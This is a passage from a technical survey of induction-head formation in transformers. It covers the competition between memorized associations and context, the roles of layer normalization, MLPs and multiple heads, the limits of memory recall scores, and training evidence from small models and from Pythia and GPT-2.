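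The threshold of one half is also low. Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as present once all three strengths exceed it, but with $n=100$ the correct label then receives only 0.504% of the attention, against 0.5% if attention were uniform. Growth then speeds up, and under the same equations a working head forms at a time of roughly $2.5n^2$, or 25,000 units. That time is still quadratic in length, but the theorem gives the time when the head starts to grow, not when it finishes.

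### Competition with memorized associations

Musat and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to a wider class of tasks, including copying after longer patterns and chains of several lookups. They also add associations that hold in every sequence, such as global bigrams. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, 28 numbers now describe the key-query and output matrices. Only four grew appreciably in training: the three strengths of the induction circuit and $\delta$, the strength of the memorized association from a common token to its usual partner.

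They tested these roles by deleting everything else from a trained model. Some test sequences could be solved only from the context, and others only from memory:

| What remains of the weights | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77% | 22% |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | 75% | 10% |
| $\delta$ | 1% | 99% |
| Any two of $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ | 0 to 5% | 0 to 6% |

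The second column shows that the two mechanisms also interfere with each other in the finished model. The memorized associations were nearly perfect on their own, but the full model seldom used them when the context favored a different prediction.

Their theorem on competition concerns the gradient. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no memorized partner, and $f_v$ the share of common queries for which the current sequence departs from the usual partner. Once the memorized association is strong, the population gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

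$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. The reason is simple. When memory already gives the right answer, the prediction error is close to zero, and the example teaches the induction circuit nothing. If 10% of queries are rare and 5% of the others depart from the usual partner, the fraction is $0.1+0.9\times0.05=0.145$, so the gradient falls to about a seventh.

This agrees with a suggestion by Bietti and colleagues about why outputs drawn from Shakespeare bigrams gave weaker memories than uniform ones. They suggested that global statistics already predicted those outputs well, so little gradient reached the induction head. This effect cannot be seen when the matrices are trained one after another without $W_F$. It could be large in ordinary text, where common phrases are predictable.

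The exact fraction holds only in the limit of a very large vocabulary and a very strong memorized association, and only if a common token's usual partner never appears among the irrelevant pairs in the context. Musat and colleagues note that their data do not guarantee this last condition, and they quantify the resulting error. In their main run, 90% of the tokens were rare and none departed from its usual partner, so the formula predicts a reduction of only 10%.

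Between them, the two papers drop training in turn but keep most of the other restrictions:

| | 2025: proofs | 2025: experiments | 2026: proofs | 2026: main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and query matrices | Merged | Separate in one run, merged in the others | Merged | Merged |
| Value and output matrices | None | Trained in one run, none in the others | Fixed, writing into orthogonal subspaces | Fixed, as in the proofs |
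| Data for each step | The whole distribution | New batches | The whole distribution | New batches |
| Starting point | Zero | Random in the run with separate matrices | Any point in the low-dimensional space | Not confined to that space |

The last row matters most for the 2026 result. Musat and colleagues prove that the low-dimensional space is invariant, meaning that a model that starts in it never leaves. They do not prove that it is attractive, meaning that a model starting elsewhere moves towards it. An ordinary random start lies outside the space, so the proof does not cover it. In their experiments, the weights became more aligned with the space during training, but much of what lay outside it remained and was still raising the loss after 250 steps. Deleting everything except the four main directions at that point lowered the training loss from 1.41 to 1.06.

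Fixed value and output matrices also become harder to justify as models grow. The proof requires every head to write into its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and later heads pass on what earlier heads wrote. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the model needs room for $(1+H)^L$ copies of the original embeddings. Two layers with one head each need 4 copies. Twelve layers with twelve heads each, the size of the smallest GPT-2, would need more than 20 trillion. In a real model these subspaces have to overlap, and Musat and colleagues offer only a sketch of how the argument might extend to trainable value matrices.

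### Freezing the opposite parts

If the induction circuit had to store its pairs in the key-query matrices, freezing those matrices should prevent the circuit from forming. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, using models based on Llama, a widely used transformer design with rotary positions, layer normalization and MLPs. They froze the query and key matrices at their random initial values and trained everything else. For comparison, they built a second variant with a fixed, random attention pattern that could not depend on the input.

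| Task | Standard model | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 key-value pairs, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chained induction lookups, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The models with frozen queries and keys formed induction heads and came fairly close to the standard model on natural text. But they fell behind sooner as the number of key-value pairs grew, so trained key-query matrices seem to help most when a head must distinguish many pairs. The fixed attention pattern failed, which shows that attention still has to depend on the input.

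This is possible because an attention score depends on the vectors that enter the head as well as on its own matrices. The algebra of the memory account shows one way it could work. In the simplified model, the previous-token head writes random tags, and the induction head's key-query matrix learns to recognize them. Suppose instead that the key-query matrix is a fixed random matrix $A$, and that the previous-token head learns the value-output matrix

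$$B=\sum_k\big(A^\top w_E(k)\big)\,w_E(k)^\top .$$

For each token $k$, this head now writes the tag $A^\top w_E(k)$. When the current token is $j$, the induction head gives that tag the score

$$w_E(j)^\top A\,A^\top w_E(k),$$

which is about 1 if $j=k$ and about 0 otherwise, as long as $A$ is large enough. The first head has learned to write tags that the second can already read. The pairs are still in an associative memory, but it is in a different matrix and a different layer. Dong and colleagues do not report where their models stored the pairs, and trained embeddings or MLPs could have done some of the work.

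Dong and colleagues build on work by Zhong and Andreas (2024), who found that transformers with frozen self-attention and trainable embeddings can solve many algorithmic tasks. This is the reverse of the simplified model, which freezes the embeddings and trains attention. Together, these experiments suggest that where a model stores a learned association depends heavily on which of its parts are trained. When all of them are trained, the association can be spread across several matrices.

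The recall score does not show how the matrices share the learned lookup. The score for $W_K^2$ uses the model's current tags, $W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k)$, as inputs. In the simplified model these tags are frozen, so a high score can only mean that $W_K^2$ has learned them. But in the construction with a frozen matrix $A$, $A$ would score close to one without ever changing, because the tags adapted to it. The high scores in the fully trained run of Bietti and colleagues therefore show that the lookup works, but not which matrix learned it. A simple test would be to restore the initial $W_K^2$ in the trained model and measure the score again. If the score stayed high, the pairs would be stored in the tags.

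## Leaving out layer normalization and nonlinear MLPs

A linear matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so one can read a stored pair without knowing what else the residual stream holds. Layer normalization and nonlinear MLPs don't treat the parts separately. Normalization divides a vector by its size, which depends on all its parts, and an MLP can respond to a combination of parts without responding to any of them alone. Bietti and colleagues left out normalization because its main benefit, stable training, matters less in small models. They replaced the last MLP with the linear matrix $W_F$, and in an appendix they discuss how normalization and MLPs would change the model.

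### How normalization changes the gradient

For a single memory $W$ with fixed embeddings, they normalize the output $o=Wx$ before the unembedding, replacing it with $\bar o=o/\|o\|$. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_k \mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\hat p(k|x)-p(k|x)}{\|o\|}\;P\,w_U(k)\,x^\top\right],\qquad P=I-\bar o\,\bar o^\top .$$

The prediction error and the outer product are the same as before. The division by $\|o\|$ is new, and makes updates larger for inputs where the memory returns a short vector. The projection matrix $P$ is also new, and removes the component of $w_U(k)$ along the current output $Wx$.

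Suppose the memory already returns $Wx=a\,w_U(y)$, where $y$ is the right answer. Every further step makes $a$ larger without normalization, but with normalization the projection maps $w_U(y)$ to zero and $a$ stops growing. A larger $a$ would not change the output anyway, because normalization removes the length of $Wx$. The rest of the gradient pushes the output away from the wrong answers, but with 65 orthogonal output embeddings this can widen the gap between right and wrong scores by less than 1%.

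With vectors of length one, no score can exceed 1, and a score of 1 would give the right answer a probability of only 4% among 65 candidates. In practice, normalization scales vectors to a length of about $\sqrt d$ and multiplies them by learned gains. For $d=128$, this length allows a score of 11.3 and a probability of over 99.9% even without the gains.

At a random starting point, $Wx$ is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding, and the projection removes only about $1/128$ of the squared length of $w_U(k)$. Bietti and colleagues conclude that normalization matters only later in training and that their analysis of single gradient steps still holds. This conclusion requires a random start, because $Wx/\|Wx\|$ is undefined at $W=0$, where the three-step theorem begins. The theorem's second and third steps also come after $W_O^2$ has changed. But attention is still spread over many positions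 by then, so the output is not close to any one answer and the projection should still remove little.

Bietti and colleagues hope that normalization also evens out common and rare tokens in the final memory. In the simplest case it does, since a common pair of strength 4 and a rare pair of strength 1 both give readings of length one after normalization. However, normalization divides all the scores in a reading by the same number, so if interference has given a wrong partner the highest score, that partner still ranks first. A transformer also normalizes the whole residual vector, not just one memory's output. If the rest of that vector has length 2 and is orthogonal to the output, a pair of strength $a$ gets the score $a/\sqrt{a^2+4}$. That is 0.45 for the rare pair and 0.89 for the common one, so the common pair's score is still twice the rare pair's, down from four times.

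### Removing normalization after training

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the scale that normalization computes for each vector with a constant, one normalization block at a time, and fine-tuned the model between removals. The losses on held-out web text were:

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned with normalization | Fine-tuned without it |
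|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The last two columns are the ones to compare, because fine-tuning on this kind of text helps by itself. Removing layer normalization makes the result worse by 0.01 to 0.07, and longer fine-tuning did not reduce this gap. A trained GPT-2 therefore needs its vectors scaled, but hardly needs a different scale for each one. This helps the memory account, because a matrix acts linearly again when its input is scaled by a constant.

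Without normalization, GPT-2 Medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The ordinary model has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount. They work by lengthening the residual vector, so that the final normalization shrinks everything else in it. Without normalization, these neurons had no effect on the loss.

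Layer normalization also affects how well one can measure a head's contribution. A common shortcut is to hold the normalization scale fixed while estimating how much a head changes the logits. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that these estimates were off by about half the size of the true effect, on average. An estimate of how strongly an induction head promotes a token could therefore be badly wrong even if the head stores exactly the pairs that the memory account predicts.

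Normalization still affected these models during training. Their weights formed under normalized gradients, which shaped the balance between common and rare pairs, and the constant scale also came from the normalized model. When Baroni and colleagues removed all the normalization blocks at once, they damaged the model beyond repair. Even gradual removal sometimes made the gradients explode, and they added a penalty on uneven vector sizes, which did part of what normalization had done. They expect training without normalization from the start to work only for small language models.

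*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that normalization can change the result of training. A linear attention layer has to learn one step of the power method, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result. Gradient descent can bring this model's loss arbitrarily close to zero only with normalization. But the task includes rescaling, which copying a token does not. For induction heads, a better test than the fully trained run of Bietti and colleagues would be to change only the normalization in the simplified model and compare the stored strengths for common and rare triggers.

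### What a linear memory cannot store

Replacing an MLP with a linear matrix limits what the model can compute, however long it trains. "Very good" and "not bad" are praise, while "very bad" and "not good" are criticism. Suppose the residual vector at the second word is the sum of the two words' embeddings, and a linear memory $W$ has to tell praise from criticism. The inputs satisfy

$$(u_{\text{very}}+u_{\text{good}})+(u_{\text{not}}+u_{\text{bad}})=(u_{\text{very}}+u_{\text{bad}})+(u_{\text{not}}+u_{\text{good}}).$$

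In general, let a memory send the pairs $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$ to the output $v$, and $\{a,d\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ to the output $v'$. Adding up each group gives

$$2v=W(u_a+u_b+u_c+u_d)=2v',$$

so the two outputs must be equal. Settling for the right ranking doesn't help. The margin by which $v$ beats $v'$ is also linear in the input, so its total over the first two pairs equals its total over the last two. It cannot be positive for both of the first and negative for both of the last. More dimensions or better embeddings would make no difference.

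An MLP escapes this limit because its hidden units can have a threshold. Bietti and colleagues write such a memory as

$$F(x)=\sum_{(i,j)} v_j\,\sigma(u_i^\top x-b),$$

where $\sigma$ returns zero for negative numbers. To store a set of two tokens, let $u_i$ be the sum of their embeddings divided by $\sqrt2$, and scale the input the same way. With orthonormal embeddings and a threshold of $b=0.75$, the unit for "very good" responds as follows:

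| Input | Overlap with the unit | Output after the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 0.25 |
| very bad | 0.5 | 0 |
| not good | 0.5 | 0 |
| not bad | 0 | 0 |

Four such units, one per phrase, solve the problem. The threshold also filters out interference. In 128 dimensions, two random embeddings typically overlap by 0.09, so for single tokens a threshold of 0.5 sets practically every such overlap to exactly zero, which stops them from adding up. But this method needs a hidden unit for every association. The 65 characters of the trigger task form 2,080 pairs, while the MLPs in the ordinary transformer that Bietti and colleagues trained had 512 hidden units. Storing every pair would require using some units for more than one pair.

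A fixed threshold also needs inputs of a predictable size. If the vector for "very bad" were twice as long, its overlap would rise from 0.5 to 1 and pass the threshold. Normalization prevents this, which is one reason to study it together with nonlinear MLPs. Bietti and colleagues leave open how training would produce memories of this kind.

### Choosing between the context and stored statistics

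The basic induction circuit looks up one token at a time and needs no such sets. The limit matters when the simplified model has to combine its two predictions, because the residual stream only adds them. After "t", $W_F$ favours the usual successors in Shakespeare, such as "h", while the induction head favours whatever followed "t" earlier in the sequence.

With fixed triggers, an easy solution is to delete the triggers from $W_F$ so that the induction head alone determines the prediction. With random triggers, "t" is a trigger in some sequences and an ordinary letter in others, and Bietti and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing between the induction head and the bigram. Their model often predicted the induction head's token, but it tended to follow the bigram when that token was already among the global bigram's top predictions.

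Bayes' rule explains why this is sensible. Suppose that 3 of the 65 characters are triggers, all equally likely to be chosen, with uniform outputs. The current character has occurred $r$ times before, and each time the same token $v$ followed, whose global probability after this character is $\pi$. The best prediction then adds the following amount to the logit of $v$:

$$\log\left(1+\frac{3}{62}\cdot\frac{1}{65\,\pi^{r+1}}\right).$$

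| Global probability of $v$ | Times seen | Best addition to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.0 |

A single "tb" is strong evidence that "t" is a trigger, because "b" rarely follows "t" otherwise, but a single "th" is hardly evidence. The right addition therefore depends on the current and retrieved tokens together. A linear matrix can only add a separate contribution from each token, while an MLP can treat the combination as a unit.

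Wang and Sato work out what the plain sum predicts. Let $q$ be the current token and $f(v)$ the number of times $v$ has followed it. If both attention layers are sharp, the logit of $v$ is approximately

$$\xi_v\approx\log\pi_b(v|q)+\tau_3\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')},$$

where $\tau_3$ is the strength of $W_O^2$. (A small correction applies if the sequence begins with $q$.) Their model has an MLP with a threshold at zero, but they construct it to return the same values as the linear $W_F$, so the nonlinearity does no work.

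For example, let $v_1$ have followed $q$ three times and $v_2$ once, while $w$ is the usual successor and has not followed $q$ in this sequence:

| Token | Global probability | Times after $q$ | Logit and probability, $\tau_3=5$ | Logit and probability, $\tau_3=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.01 | 3 | −0.86, 26% | −0.11, 40% |
| $v_2$ | 0.10 | 1 | −1.05, 21% | −0.80, 20% |
| $w$ | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69, 30% | −0.69, 22% |

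A small increase in $\tau_3$ switches the top prediction from the one favored by the stored statistic to the one favored by the context. The formula also uses only the share of times that $v$ has followed $q$, not how many times it has. If $v$ has followed $q$ every time, $v$ gains $\tau_3$ whether that happened once or ten times, although the best additions in those two cases can be as far apart as 0.01 and 6.0.

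To test the formula, Wang and Sato trained a two-layer transformer on lists of capitals and their countries, such as "Tokyo Japan", from a standard set of word analogies. They then gave it 1,000 prompts that repeated a capital, followed sometimes by one wrong word and sometimes by another, such as "Tokyo France, Tokyo France, Tokyo Peru, Tokyo". The model predicted the first word more often as its share grew, and its preference switched between the two words when they were about equally frequent, as the formula predicts for words with the same global probability.

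Sometimes the model ignored both words and answered from its stored knowledge. It did so more often when the two counts were equal, which also fits the formula, because each word then gains only $\tau_3/2$. But it also did so more often when one word had nearly all the occurrences. According to the formula, the context should be strongest in that case, so the plain sum does not fully describe even this small trained model.

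### Induction-head theory with these parts included

Chen, Bruna and Bietti explain why stored statistics end up in the feed-forward layer rather than in attention. They use a model with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer beside it, and calculate the first gradient step from zero on a finite number of sequences from their trigger task with an added noise token. The feed-forward layer always receives the trigger, so every example strengthens the same link, and the number of sequences it needs grows only logarithmically with the vocabulary size $N$. The attention layer's value matrix receives an average over the whole sequence. Its signal is weaker by a factor of $N$, and it needs on the order of $N$ sequences to learn the noise token reliably.

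Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, the key-query matrix learns to avoid it. Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that, with infinite data, the next training step favours positions after the trigger, especially those holding the correct output rather than noise. Their trained two-layer model did the same. The constructed memory $W_K^2$ has no term for this preference between tokens, because it matches only the tag, regardless of which token the position holds. An induction head trained alongside an MLP can therefore store more than the intended pairs.

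The theorem covers where a model stores associations but not thresholds, because it assumes a linear feed-forward layer. In a model with no feed-forward layer, the value matrix must also store the noise. For a small version of this memory, Chen, Bruna and Bietti prove that the noise goes into the weaker of the matrix's two main directions, and that deleting this direction leaves the predictions nearly noise-free.

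They found a similar division in Pythia-1B, a language model trained on web text. They replaced some of its MLP matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only the strongest directions, and gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The probability of the right name rose from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same method raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, with eight. MLPs evidently hold generic associations that compete with the context, but approximating the matrices this way does not always improve accuracy.

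Besides the theorem on how stored associations weaken the gradient on the induction circuit, Musat and colleagues identify an opposing effect. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, the gradient on the circuit is about $b$ times as large. Where stored associations cut the gradient to a seventh, about seven occurrences would offset the reduction. They state that their theory extends to MLPs and normalization. This holds at least for normalization of the form $x/\|x\|$, because their proof relies on swapping tokens without changing any lengths, and dividing by the length preserves that symmetry.

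An MLP can also help determine what counts as a match for the induction head. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) places one between the two attention layers. Each token in its sequences depends on several earlier "parent" tokens, such as the last two, and every sequence has new transition probabilities. Heads in the first layer copy recent tokens to each position, the MLP selects which of them to use, and the second layer attends to positions where the selected tokens match the current ones. When each token has a single parent, the mechanism is an ordinary induction head.

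Let $m_h$ be 1 if the tokens $h$ places before the two compared positions are the same, and 0 otherwise. Once the copying heads are sharp, the second layer's score, before a trainable factor, is

$$s=\sum_S p_S\prod_{h\in S}m_h,\qquad p_S=\frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'}c_{S'}^2},$$

where $S$ runs over small sets of distances and the $c_S$ are the MLP's trainable weights. The normalization makes the shares $p_S$ add up to one, so the sets compete. A purely linear match would give $m_1+m_2$ instead of the product $m_1m_2$. At a strength of 10, the sum still gives a full match about 22,000 times the weight of a half match, which is good enough if the context contains a full match. If it doesn't, the half matches attract nearly all the attention, whereas the product treats them as no match at all.

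Training selects the set of tokens that is most informative about the next token, with a penalty on size because longer matches are rarer. In the simplest case, adding a token to the set helps only if it multiplies the information by more than the vocabulary size, so the model may ignore a true parent. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that the MLP makes this selection exponentially fast. The copying heads then sharpen at a polynomial rate, and the second layer's attention grows only logarithmically.

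Their theorem trains these parts one after another, though they report similar results when everything trains together. Each first-layer head also starts with a strong preference for one distance, so the previous-token head is partly formed before training. The embeddings are one-hot, and the MLP computes polynomials. The normalization divides by a number calculated from the weights, which equals the vector's true length only when every head attends to a single token. In further experiments, ordinary layer normalization performed about as well.

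*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses standard ReLU MLPs and ordinary normalization to construct, by hand, a two-layer transformer that matches histories of any fixed length. It encodes a history as a sum of one-hot vectors weighted by powers of three, so "ab" becomes $3e_a+e_b$ and "aa" becomes $4e_a$. Without normalization, "ab" scores $9+1=10$ against itself but 12 against "aa", so the wrong history scores higher. Dividing each vector by its length changes these scores to 1 and 0.95, so the exact match scores higher. The construction proves that such weights exist, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds them.

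## One attention head per layer

Computing a memory recall score requires knowing which head to test. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, this is clear because the previous-token head can only be in the first layer and the induction head can only be in the second.

A model with two layers and one head per layer has only one pair of an earlier head and a later head. With eight heads per layer, it has 64 such pairs, and the smallest GPT-2, with twelve heads in each of twelve layers, has 9,504. When there are several heads, a set of stored associations can be split between them, duplicated across them, or moved from one to another during training. With a large vocabulary, splitting may even be necessary because a single head has limited rank.

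With $H$ heads, the second layer of the simplified model would compute

$$x''_t=x'_t+\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^{2,h}W_V^{2,h}\sum_{s\le t}b^h_{ts}\,x'_s,\qquad b^h_{ts}\propto\exp\!\big(x_t'^{\top}W_K^{2,h}x'_s\big).$$

Summing the key-query matrices of several heads does not turn them into one large memory. The heads' outputs add up, but their attention scores do not, because each head applies its own softmax. If two heads both store a pair at strength 5, each gives the right position only 37% of its attention at position 256. A single head with the sum of their key-query matrices would store the pair at strength 10 and give the right position 99%.

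### The four-head run

Bietti and colleagues trained a version of their two-layer model with four heads in each layer. In the first layer, mostly one head attended to the previous token, while in the second, several heads shared the induction behaviour. The evidence comes from attention maps, which show where each head attends but not which pairs its matrices store or how much it adds to the prediction. Bietti and colleagues note that finding the heads responsible for a given behaviour usually requires causal tests, such as switching heads off.

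### Eight heads per layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran such tests on a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, layer normalization and rotary positions. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the images, whose label the model has to give. The labels are drawn at random from a set of five for each sequence, so the model has to copy the answer from the context.

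Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the model was guessing between the two labels it had seen, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%. By then all eight second-layer heads attended more to the right label than to the wrong one. Head 3 had done so first and most strongly. Singh and colleagues then switched heads off in the finished model:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
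| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
| Head 3 only | about 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

Switching off any single head other than Head 3 changed almost nothing, but the seven other heads together nearly solve the task. Switching heads off one at a time therefore understates what they contribute. When Singh and colleagues switched heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition, whether or not they included Head 3.

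Singh and colleagues tested whether these heads are duplicates or each covers cases that the others miss, and found mixed evidence. Acting alone, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 5 alone was right on 56% of those sequences, which is below its overall accuracy, so they are probably just hard. They then gave every head perfect attention, to test copying separately from matching. Head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. That looks like specialization, but Head 3 failed on only 58 sequences in this test.

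The extra heads do speed up training. Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times, each time with a different single head active in the second layer. Every head learned the task, but later than the full model. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may be why it became the strongest in the full model, though the other heads' order by learning speed did not match their order by strength. In the solvable one-layer model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), however, spare heads add noise that persists through training unless the normalization of attention suppresses it.

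The wiring between the layers was also many-to-many. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and by leaving on one head per layer at a time, Singh and colleagues found six working pairs:

| Previous-token head (layer 1) | Induction heads it can serve (layer 2) |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

In the simplified model each token has one tag, but here each of the three previous-token heads can write its own tag, so an induction head may hold a separate memory for each. A full set of recall scores for the matching step would have 24 entries instead of one.

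With several heads per layer, the target for the output matrix $W_O^2$ is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues removed the other five first-layer heads while holding the second layer's attention fixed, and accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%. The five heads must therefore change what the induction heads copy. The constructed $W_O^2$ acts only on the scrambled embedding of the attended token, so a recall score based on that input would miss whatever the five heads add.

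### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out what causes the sudden rise in accuracy. They fixed some of the model's activations at ideal values from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. In these runs they considered only the circuit with Head 3 in the second layer, so this part of their study goes back to a single induction head.

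| Clamped to ideal values | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that three parts have to be learned together: the first layer's tags, the matching of queries to tags, and the copying of the label. These correspond to $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ in the memory account. Each part is easy to learn once the other two work. When all three start near zero, each gets a gradient proportional to the product of the other two, so learning is slow until they grow.

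Adding more kinds of character to the data delayed only matching, and adding more labels delayed only copying. This fits conclusion (4), that random triggers slow the learning of the key-query matrices because there are more pairs to match. The agreement is encouraging because the two models share little beyond the task of matching and copying.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. To clamp weights, they froze the first layer of a trained model and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization of the model. All the frozen first layers contained working previous-token heads, but these heads wrote their tags in different directions, some of which suited the new second layer better. Two training runs of the same architecture may therefore store the same association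 in matrices that are not interchangeable.

### Three possible circuits in three layers

Extra layers create the same ambiguity as extra heads. Musat and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one head in each, on sequences of four token pairs followed by a query. It can form an induction circuit in three ways:

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Strengths (first layer used, matching, output) |
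|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | $\alpha,\ \beta,\ \gamma$ |
| 1–3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | $\alpha,\ \beta',\ \gamma'$ |
| 2–3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | $\alpha',\ \beta'',\ \gamma'$ |

Musat and colleagues confined training to these seven strengths, a small part of the low-dimensional space from their proofs. In several thousand runs, $\beta$ and $\beta''$ started at random values between 0 and 0.6, and the other five started at zero. After each run, they kept one circuit at a time and named the one with the lowest loss the winner.

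The initial strength of a circuit's own parts predicted whether it would win only for circuit 2–3, which tended to win when $\beta''$ started large. Circuit 1–3 benefited from a large initial $\beta$, even though it does not use $\beta$, and circuit 1–2 seemed to need both $\beta$ and $\beta''$ to start large.

Musat and colleagues attribute this to the layers that the circuits share. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 use the same previous-token head, so they help each other. A large $\beta$ probably strengthens the gradient on $\alpha$, and layer 3 can then read the resulting tags as well as layer 2 can. Circuit 2–3 hinders both. It requires layer 2 to attend to the previous token, but circuit 1–2 requires layer 2 to match tags. It also requires layer 3 to read different tags from those that circuit 1–3 uses. A large $\beta''$ may thus help circuit 1–2 indirectly, by strengthening 2–3 at the expense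 of 1–3.

On a map of the starting values, the boundary between circuit 2–3 and either competing circuit is sharp, so a tiny change in initialization can move the whole mechanism to other layers. The boundary between the two cooperating circuits is blurred. But the map varies only two of the seven starting strengths and holds the value-output matrices fixed. Ordinary random initialization varies everything at once, and nobody has drawn such a map for a model with several heads per layer.

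### What a recall score of 50% would mean

Suppose a model has two induction heads, A and B, and 64 possible trigger characters. Head A stores the matching pairs for half of the triggers, and Head B stores them for the other half. Both heads can copy any character, with an output strength of 10.

Suppose the current character is "h", which belongs to A's half. Head A puts 99% of its attention on the position tagged "after h" and raises the logit of the character there by about 9.9. Head B has no pair for "h", so it spreads its attention evenly and adds an average of the whole sequence, which raises the logit of even a character that fills 15% of the sequence by only 1.5. The correct next character ends up with a probability of over 99%. The same happens for B's triggers, with the heads' roles reversed.

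The model is nearly perfect, and yet each head scores about 50% on recall. Compare this with two other arrangements that predict equally well:

| Arrangement | Recall of A | Recall of B | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stores every pair | 100% | about 2% | Fails on all triggers |
| Both store every pair | 100% | 100% | None |
| Each stores half | about 50% | about 50% | Fails on half the triggers |

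In all three rows, the second-layer heads together match every trigger with its tag, but Head A stores all the matching pairs in only two. A researcher who measured only Head A might report that the memory account had half failed in the third row, even though the model contains every pair the account predicts. Averaging the two recall scores would not help, because the first and third rows both average about 50%.

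One could instead count a pair as stored if any head ranks it first. This gives 100% in all three rows, but adding heads raises the score by chance. With 65 candidates, eight random matrices would score 12% and 144 would score 89%. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this problem nearly disappears. The count also doesn't measure whether the head that stores a pair affects the output. Removing heads one at a time and in groups, and testing each head alone, takes longer but distinguishes the three rows.

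A head can be useful even when its recall is zero. Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, and the model still learned the task smoothly by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. No score for the intended pairs would have detected this solution, although it did not arise by itself when there were more than two labels.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained attention-only models to predict each token from the two before it, with new statistics in every sequence. Models with one head per layer did no better than if they had used only the last token, while models with three heads per layer reached the best possible predictions. The hand-built model in *What One Cannot, Two Can* can do this kind of task with one head per layer, but the paper's proof about training assumes that one first-layer head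 is already optimal and analyses how a second one learns.

Heads with the same function can also appear in different layers in models trained on text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine random seeds of each of four small Pythia models. These heads emerged at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 steps, but their layer varied from seed to seed. Trott measured only attention, so some of these heads may not belong to an induction circuit.

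The head that performs a given role can also change within a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed a circuit in Pythia-160M that uses induction heads to work out which of two names should come next. One head began copying the name after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the steps of the algorithm stayed the same. A recall score for the first head's matrices would have collapsed at that point, even though the model could still solve the task.

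## Evidence from language models trained on natural text

Ordinary text has no marked triggers, and almost any word can begin a phrase that recurs. The repeat is often inexact, and many repeated phrases are common across texts, so a model can also store them in its weights. Researchers who work with natural text therefore rarely measure stored pairs. They mostly track how heads behave on repeated random tokens as a model trains, which tests some of the memory account's conclusions much better than others.

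### The abrupt formation of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads and a bump in the loss curve appeared in the same window. The bump was the only place where the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

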